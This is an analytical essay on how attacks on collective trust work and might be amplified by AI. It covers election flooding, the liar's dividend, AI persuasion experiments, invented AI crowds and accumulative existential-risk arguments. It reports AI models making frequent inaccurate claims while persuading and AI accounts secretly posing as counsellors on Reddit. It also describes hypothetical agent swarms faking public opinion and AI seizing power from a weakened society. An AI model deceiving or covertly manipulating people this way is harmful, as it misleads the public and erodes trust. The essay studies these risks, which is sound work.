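| Political question | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
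|---|---|---|
| Who will hold power in future? | Uncertain until people vote | Everyone knows |
| Are elections fair? | Broad agreement that they are | No agreement needed |
| Which political groups exist, and how much support do they have? | Broad agreement | The government keeps people guessing |

Uncertainty about who will win the next election is useful in a democracy because it gives parties a reason to offer voters better policies. An autocrat is safer if everyone expects him to stay in power and nobody knows how many others want him gone.

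Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 adults dislike the governor, and each of them would join a protest if she expected at least 300 others to come. If they all know how many people share their view, all 700 turn up. Now suppose the governor's staff fill the town's online groups with invented supporters, invented opposition factions and trivial quarrels. A resident who reads all this guesses that perhaps 200 people would come, so she stays at home, and the others do the same, even though they dislike the governor as much as before.

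*Democracy's Dilemma* credits the political scientist Margaret Roberts with showing that the Chinese government does something similar. In its account, officials censor public debate and also add nonsense, distractions and counter-arguments to it, so that opponents find it harder to organise. Tunisia's government lost this kind of control before the Arab Spring. It had hidden how many people hated the regime by making everyone support it in public, but it was slow to notice that citizens were telling each other on Facebook that they hated it.

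In a democracy, the governor's trick does harm instead, because voters need to know which groups are real, what they want and who might ally with whom. If a voter can't tell whether the angry farmers in her news feed are really farmers, she can't judge whether a compromise with them is possible. Farrell and Schneier call this trick flooding.

Their theory explains how one tactic could have opposite effects, but they don't measure either effect. Russia's government also has police and prisons, which may explain its stability better than confusion does. Later research on Russia's 2016 campaign, discussed below, casts doubt on whether its social media posts did much to unsettle Americans.

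### Attacking confidence in a vote

Two months later, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* (2019) that democracies can probably survive flooding better than what they call confidence attacks. These attacks target the procedures a society uses to learn what its members want, chiefly elections but also censuses and public consultations. The attacker doesn't have to alter any votes, because even a correct count won't settle an election if the losers reject it.

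Just before the 2016 American election, an online persona called Guccifer 2.0, which investigators have attributed to Russian military intelligence, suggested that the Democrats had compromised the voting system. Most people expected Donald Trump to lose, and if he had, his supporters could have combined this claim with real evidence of Russian hacking to argue that the whole election was unsound. Because he won, it is unknown how well that argument would have worked.

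The logic of a bank run also applies to elections. Parties accept defeat partly because they expect their opponents to do the same next time. A voter who thinks her side lost fairly may still want it to fight the result if she believes the other side would have fought. An attacker could therefore damage an election without convincing anyone that the count was wrong, by persuading each party's supporters that the other party's supporters no longer accept results.

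The clearest case of false doubt came from inside the United States. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump claimed that fraud had caused his defeat. Judges rejected about 60 lawsuits, and a hand recount in Georgia confirmed that he had lost the state. Polls still found that most Republicans doubted Joe Biden had won legitimately, though some may have been expressing party loyalty rather than a firm belief. On 6 January 2021 a crowd broke into the Capitol while Congress was confirming the result. The false claims did serious harm, but Congress finished its work that night and Biden took office. The episode supports Farrell and Schneier's view that attacks by insiders are as dangerous as attacks by foreigners.

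Public consultations are easier to spoil than elections because nobody checks who is taking part. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules on how internet providers treat traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, many under the names of people who had not written them. New York's attorney general later concluded that almost 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, and a 19-year-old student sent about 7.7 million opposing it.

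Both were presumably trying to win the argument, but they ended up discrediting the consultation. People who had written their own comments lost the most, because they overwhelmingly opposed the repeal and the commission now had an excuse to ignore them.

Warnings about attacks can themselves damage confidence. *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* points out that campaigns to protect elections often begin by alarming people about how vulnerable elections are. If these campaigns exaggerate the danger, they help the attacker by reducing trust in elections. The paper recommends announcing a problem together with a remedy that voters can see and understand, such as paper ballots.

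In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the vote two days before the second round. Nicușor Dan won the new election in May 2025. Nobody had shown that anyone falsified the original count, or worked out how many votes the TikTok campaign had won. The court may have been right to act, but its decision gave many of Georgescu's supporters a real event to cite when they said that officials had taken the election from them.

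### True evidence dismissed as fake

General doubt also helps people who have done something wrong. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. As the Brennan Center explains their reasoning, the more the public learns about realistic fakes, the easier it becomes to claim that a genuine recording is fake.

Suppose ten genuine recordings of politicians taking bribes come out each year, and forgers add ten fakes that nobody can tell from the real ones. A careful listener should now give each recording an even chance of being genuine. If the forgers add 90 fakes instead, she should give each recording a one-in-ten chance. A politician who really took a bribe is then much safer than before, even though the listener has reasoned well and believed nothing false.

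In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) fears that whole societies could reach a point where people sensibly discount all digital evidence, and courts, newspapers and banks spend more and more to establish what happened. The paper supports this argument with cases but doesn't measure how far this has gone. In one real case, a video showed Gabon's president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) helped set off an unsuccessful military coup.

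*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a real story about a politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. The stories covered four politicians, two from each party, none of whom was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story false. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally round.

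Both versions worked against written stories. Across the four experiments, they raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of the people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

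The denials mostly failed against video. Neither version helped in February 2021. In November 2022, the appeal to supporters raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while the appeal to uncertainty still had no effect. By then more people had heard of deepfakes and an election had just taken place, so Schiff and colleagues can't say which of these mattered, if either did. The comparison with text is imperfect because the politicians called the video a deepfake but called the written story false, and it is easier to believe that a reporter got something wrong than that somebody manufactured a video.

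These experiments also took place before convincing AI video became cheap and common. People who have since seen many good fakes may more easily believe that a genuine video is fake, so the finding that video protects the truth needs to be retested.

The effect on trust was weaker than the researchers expected. In the four experiments that compared a denial with silence, trust in the media did not fall. Belief in the scandal fell clearly only in the last of them, from 44 percent to about 35 percent, when researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. In a further experiment, a claim of misinformation won more support than an apology, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Mentioning misinformation may therefore add little to an ordinary false denial, which politicians were using long before deepfakes.

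One false denial therefore seems to help the liar without making people distrust the press in general. But only about a quarter to a third of the participants who saw no denial trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Years of such denials might also have a different effect, which a single survey can't detect. Fact-checking may remove the liar's advantage.

### AI as a persuader

AI has made it possible to argue with millions of people individually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the model's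 side than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person added less than half a point, though many people had expected AI to persuade that way. Building a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

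Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the claims it made were often inaccurate. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 percent were accurate. A typical conversation therefore included about 16 accurate claims and nine or ten inaccurate ones when the model was told to use facts, compared with no more than eight accurate claims and about two inaccurate ones otherwise.

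The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A model asked for many facts may run out of true ones. Still, training a model only to persuade is likely to make it less truthful. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

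Such a persuader can be inexpensive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used the best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. An attacker could do the same without relying on a large AI company that might refuse to help.

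A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade for money or sport. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses for beating the AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

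| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The AI had a large advantage in speed, writing 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

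In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Those who heard more false claims were about as likely as those who heard fewer to feel that the other side had made things up.

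The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Nobody has yet tested whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

Both sets of experiments dealt with policy, which is contested political knowledge. Democracies expect people to change their minds about housing or immigration, and a campaign that changed those opinions with honest arguments wouldn't be an attack. To damage collective trust in an election, an AI would have to persuade people that officials had falsified the count. A belief about an alleged crime may be easier or harder to change than an opinion about housing policy.

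In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it using facts. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Writing for the Lowy Institute, James Paterson suggests that governments could use such conversations to reach young people at risk of extremism, many of whom trust chatbots more than officials.

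Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A conversation with AI can therefore repair shared knowledge or damage it, depending on who instructs the model.

### Invented crowds

An AI can change a person's opinion by arguing with her one-on-one, but an attacker needs a crowd to change her idea of what everyone else thinks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could supply that crowd. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while writing in different styles, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

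Older networks of fake accounts were easy to spot because they mostly repeated the same message. An agent in a swarm could spend months discussing tomatoes in a gardening group before it mentioned an election. Jia Tan was similarly patient, but with a swarm, one attacker could maintain thousands of such personas.

A small number of fake accounts may be enough to mislead a small group. Suppose 30 people post regularly on a neighbourhood forum, and six of them think the council rigged a vote. If an attacker adds 20 invented residents who agree with the six, 26 of the 50 regular posters now say the vote was rigged. A reader who took the forum as a sample of the town would conclude that most of her neighbours believed it. Giving more weight to a widely held view is sensible when people have formed it separately, since 26 such people would be better evidence than six. The attack exploits this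 habit, because the 20 invented residents only repeat one person's opinion.

Schroeder and colleagues describe other possible harms, including harassment that looks like spontaneous public anger and drives journalists or officials out of public life. They also suggest that some attackers would welcome exposure, because people who learn that many voices in a forum were fake may begin to doubt the real ones. Another tactic targets AI systems. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them and future chatbots will repeat their claims.

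The paper presents most of these harms as possible rather than observed, and later evidence is still thin. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, October 2026). They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement while AI writes, translates and keeps the characters consistent.

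At least one state-backed propaganda campaign has already used AI. Wack and colleagues found that the campaign published more articles after it began doing so, and that readers in a survey experiment did not find the AI-assisted articles less credible. This shows that AI made propaganda easier to produce, but not that more people read it or were persuaded by it.

An unauthorised experiment on Reddit gives a better idea of what invented people might do in a real community. For several months up to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, sometimes posing as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. In a draft they later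 decided not to publish, the researchers claimed that the accounts changed users' minds several times as often as human commenters usually did.

That figure has never been peer reviewed, and people who visit Change My View are unusually willing to be argued with. The accounts were also used to try to win separate arguments, not to create a false impression of public opinion. But the experiment shows that AI characters could take part in a busy forum for months without its moderators noticing. Methods for finding coordinated accounts might also have missed them, since they weren't all repeating the same thing.

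Many people would never encounter such a swarm directly. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. In their study of Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues argue that this limits a swarm's direct reach but may make its indirect effects harder to correct. Journalists, officials and teachers are more likely than other people to be online. If a radio presenter mistakes invented posts for public opinion and discusses them on air, listeners hear about the posts without the clues that might have shown they were fake, and those who are offline won't see a correction posted online.

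### Why most campaigns achieve little

The best-known foreign campaign on social media seems to have changed very few minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the posts that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, put on Twitter before the 2016 American election. They surveyed almost 1,500 Americans more than once during the campaign and matched each person's answers to the accounts that person followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian posts, and most of these users were already strong Republicans. Everyone saw far more political material from ordinary news outlets and American politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

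Schroeder and colleagues accept this result but blame it partly on the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. A company that employs people to write posts can test only so many versions and run only so many accounts. That may be true, but more posts wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. An AI campaign would have to reach the others.

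Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a broader case in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that people who want false stories can already find plenty, and that people who don't want them won't read more just because more exist. Improving the quality of false content might not make it much more persuasive either, because a crude picture with a false caption can already fool people who want to believe it. They also doubted that messages tailored to individuals would be much more persuasive than ordinary ones.

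The experiments with AI conversations support their argument about tailoring, which added very little to persuasion. Their argument about quality looks weaker than it did in 2023, because conversations turned out to be considerably more persuasive than written messages. Their point about demand still holds, since people can ignore a chatbot as easily as a leaflet.

The main difficulty in applying the persuasion experiments to ordinary life is that a campaign has to get people to reply. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people, and 1 percent of them have a similar conversation and respond as the participants did. The average shift across the whole million would be about 0.13 points out of 100, falling to about 0.02 several months later. A campaign could do better by contacting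 people just before a vote or by talking to them repeatedly, but they would still have to reply.

In most of the experiments on AI persuasion, nobody argued for the other side after the AI had finished. During an election, though, a voter may hear from both parties, her family and a news programme in one evening, and both parties can use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. However, labelling a message as AI-written hasn't been found to weaken it, so the usual hope that people will dismiss anything written by AI has little support.

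These results are good evidence that AI can change the policy views of people who agree to talk to it, at least for a while, but little evidence that a hidden campaign could convert a population. They also support the liar's dividend for written reports, though so far they show a benefit to individual politicians rather than a general loss of trust. The effect of invented crowds is harder to judge. Eady and colleagues asked people about their own views and votes, so their results can't rule out that the Russian campaign made Americans misjudge one another's views. News coverage of the campaign may have contributed more to this than the posts did, because it reached nearly everyone.

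In the most convincing real case of false doubt about an election, Trump already had a large audience that trusted him and didn't depend on a hidden campaign. An outside attacker lacks such an audience, so a foreign government's best chance may be to give someone who has one a forgery or a rumour at the right moment. The false quotations attributed to Qatar's ruler worked in much the same way, by giving governments that already wanted a quarrel something to quote.

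## How separate harms could add up to a catastrophe

No attack on a bank, a reputation score or an election has come close to ending a civilisation. Albania's government lost control of the south in 1997, but the economy was growing again a year later. The argument that such attacks could cause a catastrophe depends on several smaller harms combining, so that each makes the others worse or harder to repair.

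The amount of harm needed for a catastrophe depends on how the word is defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The table adds two levels for harm within one country.

| Level | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
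| Severe harm | Money, lives or confidence, while the state keeps working | The 2008 financial crisis in the United States |
| State failure | The government's control of its territory | Albania in 1997 |
| Global catastrophe | The lives or livelihoods of about a tenth of humanity, with eventual recovery | The Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity's survival or long-term prospects, permanently | None so far |

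Albania needed foreign troops to restore order, so it could not repair the damage by its ordinary means. This was a catastrophe for one country, but far from an existential one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that severe disruption alone does not establish extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation or an irreversible loss of human control. Evidence that an attack could bring down a government therefore does not show that it could cause any of these outcomes.

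### The accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does noticeable harm.

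In the decisive case, the harm comes from one superintelligent system that reaches almost every part of society and quickly gains power. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage only some parts of society, such as the labour market or the news. But those parts depend on one another, and they gradually lose the ability to correct their own faults.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets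 crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they obstruct efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

Distrust makes this collapse harder to repair, though it doesn't start it. After an ordinary blackout, engineers restart the power stations while everyone else puts up with rationing for a few days. That is much harder if people think the rationing is a plot, or if riots keep the engineers from getting to work.

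The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis, however. Kasirzadeh says that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but an attack that leaves billions of people without electricity is one of the largest shocks imaginable. It might be disastrous even for a society with excellent institutions. A better test would begin with a bad storm or the failure of a regional bank and show how the damage spread.

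*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies a similar idea to the everyday use of chatbots. It argues that gradual harms attract less attention than sudden disasters because they are harder to recognise and trace to a cause, and that being less visible doesn't make them less important. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the harms are large.

### Harms that make each other worse

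Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes its weaknesses easier to see. (A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse.) The first claim is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would have done separately. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

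Bales assumes that over the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, and humans and their institutions still hold power. In this scenario, change is fast but slow enough for people to respond, at least with the help of AI. AI agents become common, but none tries to seize all the world's resources to pursue its goal. These assumptions rule out the usual story of a sudden AI takeover, at least at the start, so the danger has to come from more ordinary harms.

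He argues that harms interact because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which leaves the state less able to act. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes may not notice how bad things are. Disinformation can make people distrust reliable sources, so they can't agree on what the problem is. An attack on collective trust would mostly work through disinformation, but it would do more damage if the other pressures were already present.

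Bales accepts that harms can also interact in helpful ways, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies the ways a space mission could fail. His paper can therefore show that a polycrisis deserves attention but not how likely one is, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

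The step from interacting harms to existential catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument, and Bales calls it speculative. He describes three ways such a catastrophe might happen. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI systems that humans no longer control the result. Or AI systems could seize power more easily from a society already in crisis.

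Ord would count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if society still functioned, with working banks and quiet streets. Collective trust matters because people usually resist a seizure of power together, through courts, elections and strikes. Someone who no longer believes the courts are honest has less reason to defend them, and may even welcome a leader who promises to close them.

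### Why a society may need more trust than before

*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, a 2023 conference paper by Elizabeth Seger, argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. If so, trust could become inadequate without falling.

Vaccination shows how the same level of trust can be enough to stop one disease but not another. Suppose each infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity. A vaccine that fully blocks infection then stops the disease from spreading once a share 1 − 1/*R* of people are vaccinated, which is 67 percent for an *R* of 3 and 90 percent for an *R* of 10. A country where 80 percent of people trust the health service enough to be vaccinated can therefore stop the first disease but not the second.

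According to *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's account of the conference, Seger's paper divides epistemic security into three features: whether people can get information, whether their information environment is safe, and whether they respond properly to what they receive. Seger had written in 2022 that good information was easier than ever to make available, and that people struggled mainly to tell it from falsehood. Sending out more official information may therefore help little.

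But the amount of trust a society needs can also fall. With deposit insurance, a saver needn't know whether her bank is sound, although she must trust the insurer instead. If scientists can develop a vaccine in one year rather than ten, distrust has less time to do harm. Nobody has measured how much trust a society needs or how close any society is to that threshold, so the claim that the threshold is rising overall is plausible but unproven.

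### From one panic to the next

Bales's second claim is easier to judge with an example of harms interacting. Suppose a bank fails and many people lose money. They blame the government and trust it less. When depositors begin to doubt another bank, officials say it is sound, but fewer people believe them. A run on that bank is therefore harder to stop and causes larger losses, which lower trust again.

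There is good evidence, including election results after financial crises, that financial losses reduce trust in government. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), a study of European regions by Algan, Guriev and colleagues, found that trust in political institutions fell where unemployment rose after the 2008 crisis. Trust between individuals changed little, so the loss of trust didn't spread to everything people relied on.

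The evidence that distrust makes official reassurance less effective is weaker. Many Albanians treated the IMF's accurate warning about the pyramid schemes as an attack, but that was a warning, not a reassurance. In July 2024, after three children were killed in Southport in northern England, false stories about the attacker's identity spread online. Police said that a name circulating online was wrong, but a crowd still rioted. Seger puts much of the blame on slow official reporting, which left people without information and allowed rumours to spread. The rioters may not have trusted the police, or they may not have cared whether the story was true.

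Diamond's bank example shows why a fall in trust might have no visible effect for a long time. The saver in it should withdraw once she thinks a run is more than about 35 percent likely. A rumour might make her think the chance is 50 percent, and an official denial would reduce that to 10 percent if other savers believed it. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will believe the denial, she puts the risk of a run at 18 percent and leaves her money in. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance, she puts the risk at 34 percent and still leaves her money in. At a 35 percent chance, she puts the risk at 36 percent and withdraws. Official credibility can fall by half without causing any trouble, and then a small further fall starts a run.

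The final link, from disbelief to a panic that is harder to stop, is mostly conjecture. Governments can support banks financially as well as reassure depositors. In September 2007, customers of the British bank Northern Rock kept queuing for days although officials said the bank was solvent. The queues disappeared after the government promised to guarantee their deposits. In Bulgaria in 2014, state support helped stop the run on First Investment Bank, although Bulgarians have long trusted their government less than most Europeans trust theirs. A distrusted government can still end a run if depositors believe it will pay, so distrust probably makes a panic harder to stop only if people also doubt the guarantee. No study has traced the whole loop in one country.

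### An invented model of a tipping point

A small model can show what the accumulative hypothesis requires. It is an invention for explanation, not an estimate of anything in a real society. Let *T* be the level of trust, between 0 and 1, and let trust change at the rate

*T*(*T* − 0.3)(1 − *T*) − *d*

Here *d* is a steady drain on trust from attacks, scandals or anything else. Without a drain, trust above 0.3 grows until it reaches 1, because people are more willing to rely on an institution when they see that others do. Below 0.3, each person sees too few others relying on it, and trust falls to 0.

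A high level of trust can survive a drain if trust grows back as fast as it drains away. Growth peaks at about 0.085, when *T* is about 0.73 and the slope of the growth term, −3*T*² + 2.6*T* − 0.3, is zero. If the drain is larger than this peak, trust falls whatever its current level, and the high-trust state no longer exists. The table shows what happens as the drain increases.

| Drain *d* | Level where trust settles | Level below which it collapses | Sudden loss that causes collapse |
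|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | None | – | Collapses without one |

Doubling the drain on trust from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers trust only from 0.93 to 0.80, but it cuts the largest shock the society can withstand by more than two-thirds. This illustrates Kasirzadeh's idea that gradual damage lets a modest event cause a collapse.

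The model also shows how harms can interact in Bales's sense. A single harm that drains 0.03 lowers trust from 1 to about 0.95. Three such harms together drain 0.09 and lower trust to zero, not to the 0.85 or so that adding their separate effects would give.

That fall would be slow. Starting from 1, trust takes about 40 units of time to reach 0.3, and it spends more than half of them between 0.8 and 0.65, where it hardly moves. If the drain stops during that time, trust returns to 1, so an attacker would have to keep going for the whole period. Once trust is below 0.3, stopping the drain isn't enough for it to recover. At 0.25, for instance, trust still falls at a rate of about 0.009 with no drain, and only a sudden boost from outside could bring it back above 0.3.

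This irreversibility comes entirely from the factor (*T* − 0.3), which is an assumption. If the formula is instead *T*(1 − *T*) − *d*, the high-trust state still disappears once the drain exceeds 0.25, but when the drain stops, trust recovers from any level above zero. A slow decline is consistent with either formula, so finding out which is closer to the truth requires looking at whether trust recovered in societies where it had fallen.

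### Whether societies recover

Americans' trust in their government has been low for a long time. In polls collected by the Pew Research Center, about three quarters of Americans in 1958 said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. By 1980 only about a quarter did, and in 2025 it was fewer than one in five. Trust between individuals has fallen too. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 46 percent said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, compared with 34 percent in 2018. The state survived, and people went on using its money and paying most of their taxes. (Surveys are a poor warning of trouble, partly because people can say they distrust an institution and still rely on it.)

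Low trust doesn't necessarily lead to collapse in other countries either. In the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten people in Brazil and Colombia say that most people can be trusted, compared with about seven in ten in Norway. Brazil and Colombia have serious problems with crime and corruption, but they also have banks, courts and contested elections. If trust must disappear once it falls below a certain level, that level is lower than many people would guess.

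Trust can also return quickly. Thousands of American banks failed between 1930 and early 1933. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, explained on the radio what he was doing, and allowed the banks that inspectors considered sound to reopen. Within two weeks, people had put back more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. Official reassurance could still work after three years of losses. Roosevelt had the advantage of being newly elected and not having been president when the banks failed.

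The accumulative scenarios mostly leave out this kind of correction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse and treats people as onlookers. People who are losing their jobs or their privacy usually organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička therefore thinks history is likely to branch or reverse rather than decline steadily as it does in the scenarios. But he also thinks conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

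Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past societies recovered from collapse or were replaced by others. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But those connections also helped countries respond to the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and several countries were vaccinating people before the end of the year.

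Her reply is stronger on the question of who would be left to help. Albania recovered partly because Italy and other countries could send troops. If many countries were in Albania's position at once, they might have no help to spare for one another. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026) argue in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* that the impact of a financial crisis depends less on the original shock than on the response, and that a good response requires countries to cooperate. An attack that made governments distrust one another could therefore do more lasting damage than one that emptied a few banks.

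Shocks are also faster than they used to be, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed. Governments can take weeks to agree on a plan, although the American government guaranteed all of that bank's deposits within three days. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies contain most cyberattacks, and that the real concern is the rare one that sets off a financial crisis and costs trillions. Speed makes such a crisis more likely, but a loss of trillions would be severe harm like that of 2008, and the speed of a shock doesn't make its damage permanent.

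Distrust could most plausibly cause mass death by weakening the response to other dangers. Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in a 2022 paper in *The Lancet* and found that those with higher trust had fewer COVID-19 infections. If the relationship was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust between individuals about 40 percent. Countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, so the true effects may be smaller.

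These figures don't fit well with the chain from one bank panic to the next. Losses after 2008 reduced trust in political institutions but hardly affected trust between individuals, which seems to have mattered more in the pandemic. An attacker who caused a financial crisis might therefore weaken a society's defences against disease less than the accumulative hypothesis suggests.

Distrust might also kill people by interrupting trade. Steve Luby, who helped organise the Stanford conference, says in SERI's account that the trade supplying people with energy, water and food depends on trust, and that losing that trust could cause life-threatening shortages. A long interruption could be a catastrophe for a country that imports most of its food. But hungry people have strong reasons to start trading again, even with strangers they dislike, and sellers can ask for payment in advance. Grey and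 Segerie mention an argument that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely.

Distrust would probably need another danger, or someone ready to seize permanent power, before it could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a terrible engineered disease has a 2 percent chance of appearing this century. If it appeared, it would have a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if people cooperated well, and a 50 percent chance if they didn't. A complete loss of cooperation would then raise the overall risk fivefold, from 0.2 percent to 1 percent, but it would add nothing to the risk if the disease never appeared.

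## Which states, groups or AI systems could mount such an attack

Wearing down a society's trust would probably take years of steady effort, while a bank run can take a single day. A criminal with a few thousand dollars might start a bank run but would have no reason to spend ten years undermining the courts.

### Who would want to, and who could wait

The table compares the likely attackers.

| Attacker | Possible motive | Patience | Resources | Exposure to the damage |
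|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trading state | Weakening a rival | Decades | Intelligence services, money, state media | High, through exports and investments |
| Isolated state | Money, revenge, relief from pressure | Years | Hackers, some intelligence services | Low, apart from retaliation |
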